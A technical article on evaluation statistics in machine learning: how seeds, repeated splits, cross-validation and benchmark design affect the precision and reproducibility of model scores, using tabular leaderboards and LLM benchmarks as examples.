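Newer results agree with those of 2021 on the two main kinds of seed, which set the initial weights and the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a language model with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added up, the last figure would be about 0.0105. But each standard deviation comes from only five runs, so its standard error is about 35% and the gap could be due to chance.

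The 2021 study could not measure chance variation in pretraining, because every BERT run started from the same pretrained model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small Transformers on made-up statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities from only one region, either the Americas or the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other. When they fine-tuned seven of the models repeatedly with different seeds, accuracy varied much less for most of them.

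That test is harder than an ordinary random split because the mixed questions differ from the training questions. On new questions like those in training, models that failed the mixed test did as well as models that passed it. When Zhong and colleagues tested BERT on ordinary test items, its pretraining seed contributed less variance than its fine-tuning seed. The pretraining seed may therefore matter most when the test data differ from the training data.

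Studies of tuning can appear to contradict the 2021 result when they measure something else. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers methods that learn to control a system, found that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of method-dataset combinations. That comparison includes every setting in a search, even the bad ones. The spread among the best settings was much narrower and is closer to what Bouthillier and colleagues measured, since they compared only the winners of repeated searches.

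*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions against applying a variance from the 2021 study, or from any other model or set of tasks, to AI agents that carry out long tasks. The variance depends on the model, the tasks and the evaluation software together, so researchers have to measure it again for each new combination.

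## How many splits are worth running

Every extra split requires another training run, and each one improves the precision of the average less than the one before. If the between-split correlation equals the test fraction, as Nadeau and Bengio assumed, then with a test fraction of 0.2 the variance after 20 splits is only 20% above the minimum that more splits could approach, and further splits are hardly worth running. Eve and colleagues measured the benefit directly and found that it leveled off that early for some models but was still growing after 100 splits for others.

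### Measuring the benefit in test items

Their method needs far more labelled data than a normal benchmark has. They took large public datasets, reserved most of each as a near-exact reference, and pretended that a researcher had only a small *study set*. One set of tissue images left 244,912 for the reference. On that many images, the measured accuracy of a model has a standard error of at most 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 4 points on a test part of 100 images at 80% accuracy. The procedure is as follows:

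1. Draw a study set at random and split it, with a test fraction of 0.2.
2. Train a model, and subtract its score on the reference set from its score on the test part.
3. Do this for K random splits of the same study set, and average the K differences.
4. Score the model from the first split on larger and larger test sets made of other unused examples, again subtracting its reference score.
5. Repeat everything with new study sets, and calculate how much the results of steps 3 and 4 vary.

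The subtraction in step 2 isolates the test noise, which is the error from testing on a particular set of items. If one split happens to produce a better model, both of its scores rise and the difference stays about the same.

The *sample gain* is how many times larger than one test part a single test set would have to be for its noise to have the same variance as the average over K splits. For example, DenseNet121, an image network, had a gain of 7.8 with 20 splits and test parts of 100 images, so the average over those splits was as precise as one test on 780 images. The standard deviation of the test noise was smaller than for a single split by a factor of √7.8, or about 2.8.

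Unlike the spread of scores within one dataset, the gain reflects chance in which examples the researcher collected, because each replication starts with a new study set.

### Gains from 5 to 200 splits

Eve and colleagues simulated a linear regression task with five inputs and 1,000 training examples, and ran 1,000 replications. They compared ridge regression (a linear model that shrinks its coefficients), ExtraTrees (an average of 200 randomised decision trees), a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units, and "random features" (ridge regression on 50 random transformations of the inputs, with new transformations drawn for each fit).

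The real tasks were detecting cancer in small images of lymph-node tissue, with study sets of 500, and predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, with study sets of 1,250. Each task had 50 replications.

| Task | Model | Gain, 5 splits | Gain, 20 splits (95% interval) | Gain, 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression | Ridge regression | 2.7 | 4.1 (3.5–4.7) | 4.8 |
| | ExtraTrees | 3.0 | 4.3 (3.6–4.9) | 4.9 |
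| | Small neural network | 3.3 | 6.8 (6.0–7.7) | 9.9 |
| | Random features | 3.6 | 8.6 (7.3–10.2) | 14.8 |
| Tissue images | DenseNet121 | 4.7 | 7.8 (5.7–11.9) | – |
| | MobileNetV2 | 4.6 | 7.6 (5.4–12.2) | – |
| | WideResNet101 | 5.3 | 11.1 (7.9–16.7) | – |
| | Vision Transformer | 5.9 | 8.6 (5.7–13.9) | – |
| Yelp reviews | BERT | 3.7 | 7.4 (5.2–11.1) | – |
| | XLM-RoBERTa | 3.6 | 11.1 (7.9–16.7) | – |
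| | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 6.1 (4.3–9.8) | – |

Every gain was still rising after five splits. Going from 20 splits to 200 takes ten times as much computation, but reduces the standard deviation of the test noise by only about 8% for ridge regression, compared with 24% for random features.

The results on real data are much less precise. On the simulated task, Eve and colleagues found that with 50 replications, their nominal 95% intervals contain the right value only about 90% of the time, and the estimated gains tend to be 3% to 14% too high. The gains above 5 with five splits are probably due to this kind of noise.

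A large gain also doesn't mean the final score is precise. The gain is relative to the procedure's own single-split result, so a procedure with very noisy single-split scores can have a large gain and still have a less precise average than one whose scores vary less.

### Why models with changing errors gain more

If half of the models trained on different splits misclassify a test image, a single split records that image as right or wrong by chance. Over many splits, its average result approaches one half and this noise averages out. An image that every model misclassifies counts as an error every time, so classifying it again adds no information.

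If all the models make the same mistakes, extra splits help only by bringing more of the study set into the test parts. With a test fraction of 0.2, the whole study set is five times as large as one test part, so the gain cannot exceed a factor of 5. Ridge regression and ExtraTrees came close to that limit. The neural network and random features exceeded it because their errors changed from one split to the next.

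Eve and colleagues express this as *redundancy*, w, the test fraction multiplied by the correlation between two models' losses on the items they were both tested on. For accuracy, the loss on an item is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose the test fraction is 0.2, and two test parts of 100 images have 20 images in common. Each model gets 5 of these 20 wrong, including 3 that both get wrong. The correlation between their losses is 0.467, and the redundancy is 0.2 × 0.467, or 0.093.

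If the shared items are the only link between the test noise of two splits, then w is the correlation between them. Putting it into the variance formula for an average of dependent scores gives

gain ≈ K / (1 + (K − 1)w).

With 20 splits and a redundancy of 0.2, the gain is 20/(1 + 19 × 0.2) = 20/4.8, or about 4.2. With a redundancy of 0.05, it is 20/1.95, or about 10.3. As the number of splits K grows, the gain approaches 1/w, where w is the redundancy.

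| Redundancy | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 20 |

The formula worked well on the tissue images, where the median ratio of predicted to measured gain was 1.04 over 36 combinations of network, training size and metric. It is less accurate with very few examples because it ignores a second link between splits. An item in one split's test set is usually in another split's training set, and in a tiny dataset each training item strongly affects the model. With five training examples in the simulated task, the formula predicted a gain of about 7 to 10 for 20 splits from the small neural network's redundancy, but the measured gain was 2.9.

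Tuning on every split can make the errors more varied. For the small neural network, the redundancy fell from 0.065 with fixed settings to 0.028 with a grid search, and the gain with 20 splits rose from 6.8 to 14.2. ExtraTrees hardly changed, with gains of 4.3 and 3.8, because the grid search chose nearly the same settings every time. A random search on the neural network gave an apparent gain of 31.5, more than the number of splits, because it occasionally picked terrible settings. Several of these were on the first split, which inflated the single-split variance used for comparison. A calculation less sensitive to those runs gave a gain of 16.1.

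### When to stop

Measuring the gain requires the huge reference set, but calculating redundancy requires only the study set and the models already trained. Eve and colleagues suggest calculating redundancy after three splits, or after five for a steadier estimate. Further splits will add little if redundancy is close to the test fraction, but they may be worth running if it is low.

The preregistered test covered 243 simulated combinations of data and model, with 50 runs of each. The 12,150 runs were sorted by their redundancy after three splits and divided into thirds.

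| Redundancy after three splits | Share of runs with a gain of at least 7 by 20 splits |
|---|---|
| Lowest third | 33.9% |
| Middle third | 2.0% |
| Highest third | 2.3% |

No run in the highest third for redundancy reached a gain of 10 by 20 splits, or of 20 by 200 splits. The rule is therefore much more useful for deciding when to stop than for predicting that more splits will help, since two-thirds of the runs with the lowest redundancy didn't reach a gain of 7 either. The evidence on very large gains is also narrow, because the runs that passed those two higher thresholds came from 11 combinations for each threshold, all using a single decision tree.

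The rule is unreliable with fewer than about 20 labelled training examples, because the test parts then have so few items in common that the correlation is very noisy or impossible to calculate. With ten training examples, only a third of runs produced a correlation after three splits. For training sets this small, Eve and colleagues recommend running more splits whatever the rule indicates, since going from 5 to 20 splits still brought some gain for every model they tried.

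The method works only with metrics that give each item a separate loss, such as accuracy and squared error. It can't be used with F1 or with the area under the ROC curve, which compares pairs of items. The formula also assumes random splits, so it doesn't apply to the folds of a single cross-validation, which have no test items in common and therefore nothing to correlate.

### Twenty fresh splits or twenty reruns

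Eve and colleagues also compared fresh splits with the common practice of rerunning one split with new seeds. They used the simulated regression again, this time with 100 training examples. In each of 1,000 replications, they trained 20 models on 20 fresh splits and another 20 on one fixed split, changing only the seed.

| Model | Gain, 20 fresh splits | Gain, 20 reruns on one split |
|---|---|---|
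| Ridge regression | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| ExtraTrees | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Random features | 9.3 | 2.3 |

Ridge regression has no internal randomness, so all its reruns were identical. ExtraTrees already averages out most of its randomness over 200 trees. The other two models benefited from reruns, but fresh splits still left test noise with about half the standard deviation that reruns did.

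For random features, 65% of the noise variance changed with the seed. The other 35% was common to all reruns, so the gain could not exceed 1/0.35, or about 2.9, no matter how many reruns there were.

In Jordan's 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10, noise that changed with the seed made up about 43% of the test noise. By the same calculation, reruns could help at most as much as using a test set 1.7 times as large.

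### Random splits or folds

If a model's success on an example did not depend on which examples it was trained on, a single five-fold cross-validation would reach a gain of 5 after five fits, because it tests every example once. Twenty random splits would reach only 4.2.

On the tissue images, with study sets of 300, five-fold cross-validation gave the higher gain after five fits for all three convolutional networks (6.3 against 3.5 for DenseNet121). After 20 fits (four rounds of five folds), neither method was clearly ahead. Cross-validation is therefore the better choice for someone who can run only five or ten fits, and the choice matters less with more fits.

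O'Connell and Speiser prove that, under some conditions on the model, a fixed number of fits is best used for one cross-validation with as many folds as possible. With 20 fits, that means one round of 20 folds rather than four rounds of five. Each fit then trains on 95% of the data instead of 80%, so the two scores measure the procedure at slightly different training sizes.

Stratifying the splits by class requires no extra runs, and Eve and colleagues recommend it for all classification tasks. It halved the variance of the Vision Transformer's single-split accuracy but made no clear difference to the three convolutional networks. The Vision Transformer had learned so little that it often predicted the same class for nearly every image, so its accuracy depended on how many images of each class were in the test set.

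### Variation among the trained models

All the models trained on one study set may be better or worse than usual because of the examples in it. The sample gain is designed to exclude this source of uncertainty by subtracting the reference score, but a real benchmark score still includes it.

Suppose test noise contributes 4 units of variance to a single-split score and differences between trained models contribute another 4, of which 3 are common to all models from the same study set. Twenty splits with a sample gain of 10 reduce the variance from test noise to 0.4 and the variance from model differences to 3.05. The total falls from 8 to 3.45, a factor of 2.3 rather than 10.

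How much extra splits help depends on the task. With study sets of 500 tissue images, the difference in true accuracy between DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, averaged over 20 models each, had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across study sets, much smaller than the 4 points of test noise in a single split. For BERT and XLM-RoBERTa with 3,000 training reviews, the standard deviation across study sets was 1.9 points, while the test noise left after 20 splits was at most about 0.8 points for either model. More splits of the same reviews would have done little to reduce the variation across study sets.

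*On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation* (Vanwinckelen and Blockeel, 2012), an older paper, shows what can happen when researchers judge precision by the number of repetitions. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel also used large datasets as stand-ins for populations. They drew samples of 200 or 1,000 examples from nine datasets and trained a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier on each sample. They then ran ten-fold cross-validation 1, 10 or 30 times, calculated the usual 95% interval, and checked whether it contained the true accuracy of the model trained on the whole sample.

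| Rounds of ten-fold cross-validation | Intervals containing the true accuracy | Average error, 200 examples | Average error, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 of 36 | 3.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11 of 36 | 2.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 30 | 7 of 36 | 2.9 points | 1.2 points |

In Vanwinckelen and Blockeel's results, the confidence intervals shrank with every repetition, but the estimates barely moved closer to the true values. They conclude that repeated cross-validation is not useful for judging a model that someone is about to deploy. The counts and averages are calculated from their published results.

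This does not contradict the large sample gains. One round of ten-fold cross-validation already tests every example, so repeating it adds much less than repeating a single split. They also wanted to estimate something different, the accuracy of one particular model. Some repetition did help on the smaller samples, where the average error fell by about a fifth over the first ten rounds.

### Rankings and failed runs

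For ranking two models, extra splits help most when the gap is moderate. In the tissue task with study sets of 500 images, DenseNet121 was 3.6 points more accurate than WideResNet101 on the reference set. A single split ranked them correctly in 72% of replications, and 20 splits did so in all 50. MobileNetV2 led DenseNet121 by only 0.3 points, and there the share rose from 46% to 70%. (Ties counted as failures, which lowers the single-split figures.)

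The benefit was far larger when Eve and colleagues ranked three versions of ExtraTrees with 2, 20 and 200 trees, where more trees are always better. To get the full order right 95% of the time, they needed a study set about a tenth as large with ten splits as with one, and about 1/130 as large with 200 splits. The versions differ mainly in how much of their own randomness they average out, which probably means that much of the noise in the comparison was new on every split. A comparison of two unrelated architectures is unlikely to benefit as much from extra splits.

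With 3,000 training reviews, BERT had the best average score because a few XLM-RoBERTa runs failed, but it did not win on most splits. In such cases, the number of splits affects which model ranks first. In an invented example, model A scores 0.60 on 19 splits out of 20 and 0.20 on the other, for an average of 0.58, while model B always scores 0.59. B ranks first if at least one of A's runs fails, which happens 5% of the time with one split, 23% with five splits, and 64% with 20.

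The real results followed this pattern. BERT had the higher average in 24% of replications with one split, 30% with five and 56% with 20. With a single split and a larger test set, BERT came first in at most 18% of replications. A larger test set measures one trained model more precisely, but it doesn't show how often training fails.

With twenty splits, 56% of the 50 replications found the ranking by average (95% interval about 42% to 69%), so a researcher with one study set had roughly an even chance of finding it. The ranking itself is also somewhat uncertain, because BERT led by 0.56 points across 1,000 models of each kind, with a p-value of 0.037.

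### Significance within one run

Researchers normally have one study set, and they may want a significance test as well as a ranking. Eve and colleagues applied the corrected resampled t-test to the tissue networks. In 14 combinations of two networks and a training size, the reference set showed a real difference between the networks. With 20 splits, the test never detected the difference in nine of these combinations, and it detected it at most 32% of the time in the other five. For DenseNet121 and WideResNet101 with study sets of 500, the average over 20 splits ranked the two networks correctly in every replication, but the difference was significant in only 10% of them.

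More splits made little difference because the corrected standard error cannot fall below a certain floor, however many splits are run. This floor is probably too high for these networks, because the correction assumes a correlation of 0.2 and their redundancy was roughly 0.03 to 0.10. If the true correlation for the paired differences were 0.05, the corrected standard error with 20 splits would be about 1.7 times too large.

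To check whether the test was too strict, Eve and colleagues also compared each network with itself, using two sets of splits from the same study set. The test found a significant difference in fewer than 3% of cases on average, which they regard as consistent with the intended 5%. But an unusual study set affects both sides equally, so this check can't show how the test behaves when the examples happen to favour one of two different networks.

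*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) uses large-sample theory to show that averages over many splits are approximately normal under weak conditions. Intervals based on this normal approximation can still miss the true value too often for the difference between two models, so Fava derives a separate method for comparisons that accounts for the dependence between splits.

The same paper offers a measure of whether there are enough repetitions for p-values to be reproducible with other splits of the same data. Fava also describes an algorithm by Ritzwoller and Romano that chooses the number of splits so that the average estimate is reproducible in this sense. The algorithm treats the dataset as fixed, so it can require more splits after the precision for new data has stopped improving.

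### The chance of finding the same winner again

Xue, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *We Need to Talk About Reproducibility in NLP Model Comparison*, define the reproducibility of a ranking as a probability. If model A is truly better than model B, it is the chance that A also comes out ahead when someone draws new splits of the same corpus by the same scheme. It depends on the *signal-to-noise ratio*, s, which is the average estimated difference divided by its standard deviation over repeated draws. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the reproducibility is at least

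s² / (1 + s²).

This bound is loose. In one of their experiments s was 1.26, which guarantees a reproducibility of 0.61, and the measured value was 0.89.

In one proposed scheme, *blocked 3×2 cross-validation*, the researcher divides the corpus into four equal blocks, trains a model on two and tests it on the other two, then swaps the pairs and repeats. Four blocks can form two pairs in three ways, so this takes six fits, and every example is tested exactly three times. The researcher can average the six scores, or have the three models that did not train on an example vote on its label and then score the voted labels.

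Xue and colleagues compared close pairs of models on three tasks: finding the parts of Chinese sentences that play a role in an event, finding names in English text, and dividing Chinese sentences into short phrases. They repeated each scheme 1,000 times. The random splits used eight parts of the data for training and one for testing.

| Task | One random split | Six random splits | 3×2, average | 3×2, vote |
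|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event roles | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Names | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Phrases | 0.59 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The paper's figures suggest that the spread of the averages keeps shrinking beyond about five random splits, although the paper reports that it hardly did and attributes this to overlap between training sets. For a fixed corpus, random splits are independent draws, so averaging six of them should raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √6. This predicts ratios of 0.44, 1.25 and 0.48 for the three tasks, and the measured values were 0.41, 1.26 and 0.48. Doubling the splits from five to ten narrows the spread by 29%, which is easy to overlook in a box plot.

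If the averages are roughly normally distributed, reaching 95% reproducibility would take about 80 random splits for event roles, 11 for names and 70 for phrases. The models in each of these pairs differed by less than 0.4 points of F1. Xue and colleagues found that when the difference is large, as between BERT and a conditional random field, any single split gives the same winner. As with Bouckaert and Frank's replicability, high reproducibility doesn't show that the winner would be better on new data.

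Xue and colleagues recommend a "mixture" of the two 3×2 estimates, the average and the vote. The mixture had the highest reproducibility, or tied for it, in all three tasks (0.71, 0.94 and 1.00). It uses whichever estimate gives A the larger lead, so it puts A ahead whenever either estimate does and cannot have lower reproducibility than either. If the two models were equally good, the rule would favour whichever one the researcher called A.

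The 3×2 scheme also trains on only half the data, and its advantage on the phrase task came partly from a larger gap between the models at that training size. Xue and colleagues assume that the model that does better with half the data also does better with all of it. That assumption failed over a wider range of sizes in the tissue task, where DenseNet121 was ahead of MobileNetV2 with 80 training images but behind it with 240.

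## One split or sixty on leaderboards for tabular data

A leaderboard that ranks methods by their average result over many datasets needs far fewer splits of each dataset than a comparison on one dataset. An unlucky split can change which method wins on a dataset, but that dataset is only a small part of the average. The best measurements of this effect come from two leaderboards for tabular data, where each row of a table is an example and a model predicts one column from the others.

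### TabArena and BeyondArena

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. They launched the leaderboard with 16 models, and developers have since added many more. By mid-November 2026 it listed 109 entries, according to Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026). An entry is one configuration of a model, such as the model with default settings or after tuning.

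*Beyond IID* (Purucker and colleagues, 2026) followed with BeyondArena, which has 142 datasets and started with 11 models in 27 configurations. Random splits suit 103 of the datasets. Another 18 need grouped splits, which keep all the rows from one patient or hospital on the same side of the split, and 21 need temporal splits, which train on earlier rows and test on later ones. Running more splits can't make up for using the wrong kind. When Purucker and colleagues tried random splits on two of the grouped datasets, almost every model had an error of zero on one, and the rankings changed considerably on both.

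The row counts below come from *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026), a study of tuning that uses both benchmarks.

| | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 51 | 142 |
| Rows per dataset | 748 to 150,000 | 155 to about 1.3 million |
| Splits per dataset | 9 or 30 | 1 to 60 |
| Models at launch | 16 | 11 |

TabArena and BeyondArena both rely mainly on three-fold cross-validation and repeat it more often on small datasets, where chance has more effect. In TabArena, 17 datasets have 30 splits and the other 34 have nine. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) counts 816 combinations of dataset and split in total. With one split per dataset, there would be 51. BeyondArena uses 60 splits for datasets with fewer than 500 training rows and a single split for the very largest. Its first set of results took about 16 years of machine time and cost roughly $50,000.

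The error measure is one minus the area under the ROC curve for tasks with two classes, log-loss for tasks with more classes, and root-mean-square error for numerical predictions. The leaderboards compare methods within each dataset and then combine the comparisons, because averaging a log-loss with an error in dollars would be meaningless. A method's *win rate* on a dataset is the share of the other methods that it beats.

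The main ranking uses *Elo*, a rating system from chess. If one method's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning on a dataset is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to a 91% chance of winning. Elo does not measure the size of each win, so the leaderboards also report *improvability*, the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given method's. A method with an error of 0.10 has an improvability of 20% if the best error on that dataset is 0.08.

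Elo and average improvability can favour different methods. In BeyondArena's first results, a tuned neural network called RealMLP had the highest Elo, but TabPFN-2.6 had the lowest average improvability (9.6%, against 10.3% for RealMLP). TabPFN-2.6 is a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the others without further training.

### Agreement between splits

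To find out how much computing they could save, Purucker and colleagues measured how similarly the splits of each dataset rank the methods. For each pair of splits, they ranked the methods by their errors on each split and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. If four methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one split and 2, 1, 3, 4 on the other, the correlation is 0.8. The dataset's agreement, r, is the average correlation over all pairs.

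The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, predicts the agreement between two rankings that are each based on k splits:

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Setting this equal to a target Φ and solving for k gives the number of splits the dataset needs:

k = Φ(1 − r) / (r(1 − Φ)).

Purucker and colleagues round the result up and cap it at the number of splits available. With a target of 0.8, a dataset needs one split if r is 0.8, four if r is 0.5, and 16 if r is 0.2. They named the resulting subset BeyondArena-Core and compared it with a "Lite" version that uses one split per dataset, an idea Erickson and colleagues had introduced for TabArena.

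Splits can agree closely overall and still rank the best methods differently. Suppose 27 methods fall into three tiers of nine. Every split puts the tiers in the same order but shuffles the methods within each tier at random. The expected correlation is 0.89, so one split is enough according to the formula, even though the order of the top nine is random. Agreement can also be high because the dataset suits one method.

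### Steady averages, unsteady datasets

Purucker and colleagues then checked how much win rates changed with fewer splits. For the overall ranking, they compared each method's average win rate on fewer splits with its average on all the splits. For single datasets, they repeatedly drew the smaller number of splits at random and measured how much the win rates varied.

| | One split per dataset | Core |
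|---|---|---|
| Computing, compared with all splits | about 1/9 | about 1/5 |
| Average change in methods' overall win rates | well under 1 point | well under 1 point |
| Movement of win rates on the least stable datasets | over 20 points | under 10 points |

Among 27 methods, a 20-point change on one dataset is a move of about five places. If the rankings on each split were random, the average change would be about 26 points, so a single split of the least stable datasets is weak evidence of which method is better on them.

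The overall win rates barely move because errors on different datasets largely cancel out. Suppose that using one split gives a method's win rate an error with a standard deviation of 25 points on 20 of the datasets and 5 points on the other 122. If the errors are independent, the variance of their average is

(20 × 25² + 122 × 5²) / 142² = 0.77,

which is a standard deviation of 0.88 points. The overall win rate is then steady to within about a point, even though 20 of the datasets are almost useless on their own.

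It is reasonable to assume that the datasets are independent, because they don't share rows the way splits of one dataset do. A leaderboard can therefore use more datasets in place of most of its repeated splits, but someone who wants a precise result on one dataset still needs the repeated splits.

Earlier evidence from TabArena supported the same conclusion. Erickson and colleagues found similar overall results with one split per dataset. *TabPrep* (2026) used three splits instead of nine or 30, and a check with LightGBM alone showed only a minor difference.

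### Choosing a model for one dataset

A stable overall ranking is a good basis for choosing a default method, but the default is often not the best method for a particular table. In BeyondArena's first results, RealMLP led TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model, by 78 Elo points. RealMLP led because it rarely did badly, although it came first on the equivalent of about 10 of the 142 datasets, compared with about 33 for TabICLv2.

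Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, tested extreme cases by adding imaginary methods to the TabArena results. One that finished sixth on every dataset could top the Elo ranking. Another, which finished either first or last on each dataset, stayed out of the Elo top ten even when it was first on more than half of them.

They also found that nine of 27 real models were significantly better than all others on at least one dataset. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 had similar averages, but each was unmatched on several datasets. Someone choosing between them by overall rank would miss these differences.

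The count of nine is probably too high. Tschalzev and colleagues applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the per-split differences, which treats overlapping splits as independent. For 30 splits with a test fraction of one third, the standard error in the corrected resampled t-test is four times that in the ordinary t-test. The Wilcoxon test has no such correction, so some of the models may count as unmatched because of the particular rows in the dataset.

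Wins on individual datasets are even weaker evidence when each dataset has one split. Erickson and colleagues intend TabArena-Lite for academic studies, and they consider a new model worth publishing if it beats the others on at least one dataset. But if a new model were exactly as good as 26 rivals on all 51 datasets, and chance alone decided which model came first on each, the new model would still come first at least once about 85% of the time. A researcher claiming such a win should repeat the comparison on more splits of that dataset. Purucker and colleagues recommend Core for any result about individual datasets, and consider one split sufficient for overall averages.

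A practitioner with a new table can use the overall ranking to pick a few candidate models, then compare them on several splits of that table.

### Near-tied leaders

Even steady averages may not separate the top methods. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the BeyondArena standings from October 2026, which had 41 entries. Kumo-Tabular-Medium was second with 1,378 Elo points and TabPFN-3.5 was third with 1,377. Their win rates were 78.8% and 78.6%, and a different choice of splits could reverse a gap that small.

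More splits would settle whether Kumo-Tabular-Medium or TabPFN-3.5 did better on these 142 datasets, but not which would do better on others. Each model's rating has a 95% interval of nearly 40 points on either side. The order also depends on the type of task. Kumo-Tabular-Medium led by 54 points on the 44 regression datasets, while TabPFN-3.5 led by 20 on the 98 classification datasets.

A calculation shows why extra splits hardly narrow such intervals. Suppose a method's true win rate has a standard deviation of 30 points across datasets, and a single split adds an independent error of 10 points.

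| Datasets | Splits of each | Standard error of the overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| 142 | 60 | 2.5 points |
| 284 | 1 | 1.9 points |

Sixty times as many splits reduce the standard error by only 5%, while twice as many datasets reduce it by 29%.

Even so, confirming very small gaps would take an unrealistic number of datasets. In BeyondArena's first results, the second to fifth places were within 19 Elo points of each other. By the Elo formula, the second-placed method should beat the fifth on about 53% of datasets. A test that counted only wins and losses would need roughly 1,300 datasets for that advantage to reach significance. A test that also uses the size of each difference may need fewer.

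Larger gaps are easier to establish. Purucker and colleagues ran Wilcoxon tests across all 142 datasets, corrected for the number of comparisons, and found significant differences in 260 of the 351 pairs of configurations. In TabArena, Erickson and colleagues found no significant differences among a group of top models.

### The choice of datasets

Oh (2026), in *Position*, tested how much TabArena's rankings depend on particular datasets. For each pair among the top 20 entries, Oh calculated the smallest share of datasets whose removal would reverse the order of their average errors. Removing a fifth or less was enough for 59% of pairs in two-class tasks, 52% in multiclass tasks, and 55% in regression. A fifth or less means at most six of the 30 two-class datasets and one of the eight multiclass datasets.

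These figures describe the worst case, because Oh removed the datasets whose removal would affect the results most. Oh also averaged raw errors, so a regression dataset with large values, such as house prices, can outweigh all the others. TabArena's Elo ranking does not have that problem. Oh's other point, which applies to any average, is that datasets with shared sources or design choices are not independent, so adding more of them reduces the uncertainty less than adding the same number of independent datasets would.

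Collecting datasets by different rules can also change which model leads. Purucker and colleagues compared 49 TabArena datasets with 20 new ones that met the same basic requirements on size and random splitting. Foundation models led on the first group and RealMLP on the second, which had more large tables and more columns with many categories. A confidence interval based on the first group would not have accounted for this difference.

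Within BeyondArena, foundation models ranked first on datasets with up to 10,000 training rows, and RealMLP ranked first on larger datasets and on temporal and grouped data. A user whose tables resemble one of these subsets has reason to prefer that subset's ranking to the overall one, but fewer methods can be told apart on a smaller set of datasets. On the 18 grouped datasets, Purucker and colleagues found significant differences for only 18 of the 351 pairs of methods.

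## Language models that are not retrained for the benchmark

A company usually trains a large language model once, for general use, and testers then give it the benchmark questions. This leaves no training split to redraw, whereas researchers can retrain a fine-tuned model on each split. The score can still change if the test contains different questions, or if the testers use another prompt or grading method. It can also change when the model answers the same questions again, because most language models choose their words partly at random.

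A current example is HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which is a set of very hard questions from many subjects. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, added it to an index of several benchmarks in October 2026. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. For a model that answers 68% of them correctly, the binomial formula gives a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval from 65% to 71%.

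This treats the 1,000 questions as a random sample from a much larger population of similar questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) states this assumption explicitly and acknowledges that the population is hypothetical, since nobody draws benchmark questions from an existing pool. Without the assumption, the score would describe only these 1,000 questions.

### Random subsets in place of splits

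The nearest equivalent of repeated splitting is to draw many random subsets of the questions and score the model's existing answers on each. This takes almost no computing, but the spread over subsets is not the standard error of the full score. Small subsets are noisier than the full test, while large subsets share most of their questions and so can hardly differ. If each subset has m of the N questions, without repeats, the standard deviation of its score is

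√( p(1 − p)/m × (1 − m/N) ).

The second factor is the *finite-population correction*. Multiplying the standard deviation by √(m/(N − m)) gives the standard error of the score on all N questions. The figures for a score of 68% on HLE-Diamond are as follows.

| Questions per subset | Standard deviation over subsets, points | Multiply by | Standard error of the full score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
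| 100 | 4.4 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 900 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and drew random sets of 40 tasks from its 500. A system's score typically had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across these sets. Multiplying by √(40/460) gives about 2.1 points for a score on all 500 tasks. Reporting the unscaled spread would make the full score look about three times too noisy with sets of 40 tasks, or about three times too precise with sets of 460.

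The bootstrap needs no rescaling because each of its samples is as large as the full test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that it gives the same variance as the direct calculation. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain accuracy.

### Question noise and answer noise

Let xᵢ be a model's chance of answering question i correctly. *Question noise* arises because these chances differ, so another set of questions would have had another average. *Answer noise* arises because the model gets question i right on some attempts and wrong on others. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its score is

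( variance of x + average of x(1 − x) / K ) / n.

With one answer per question, the two terms add up to p(1 − p)/n, so the 1.5 points for HLE-Diamond already include both kinds of noise. More answers per question reduce only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

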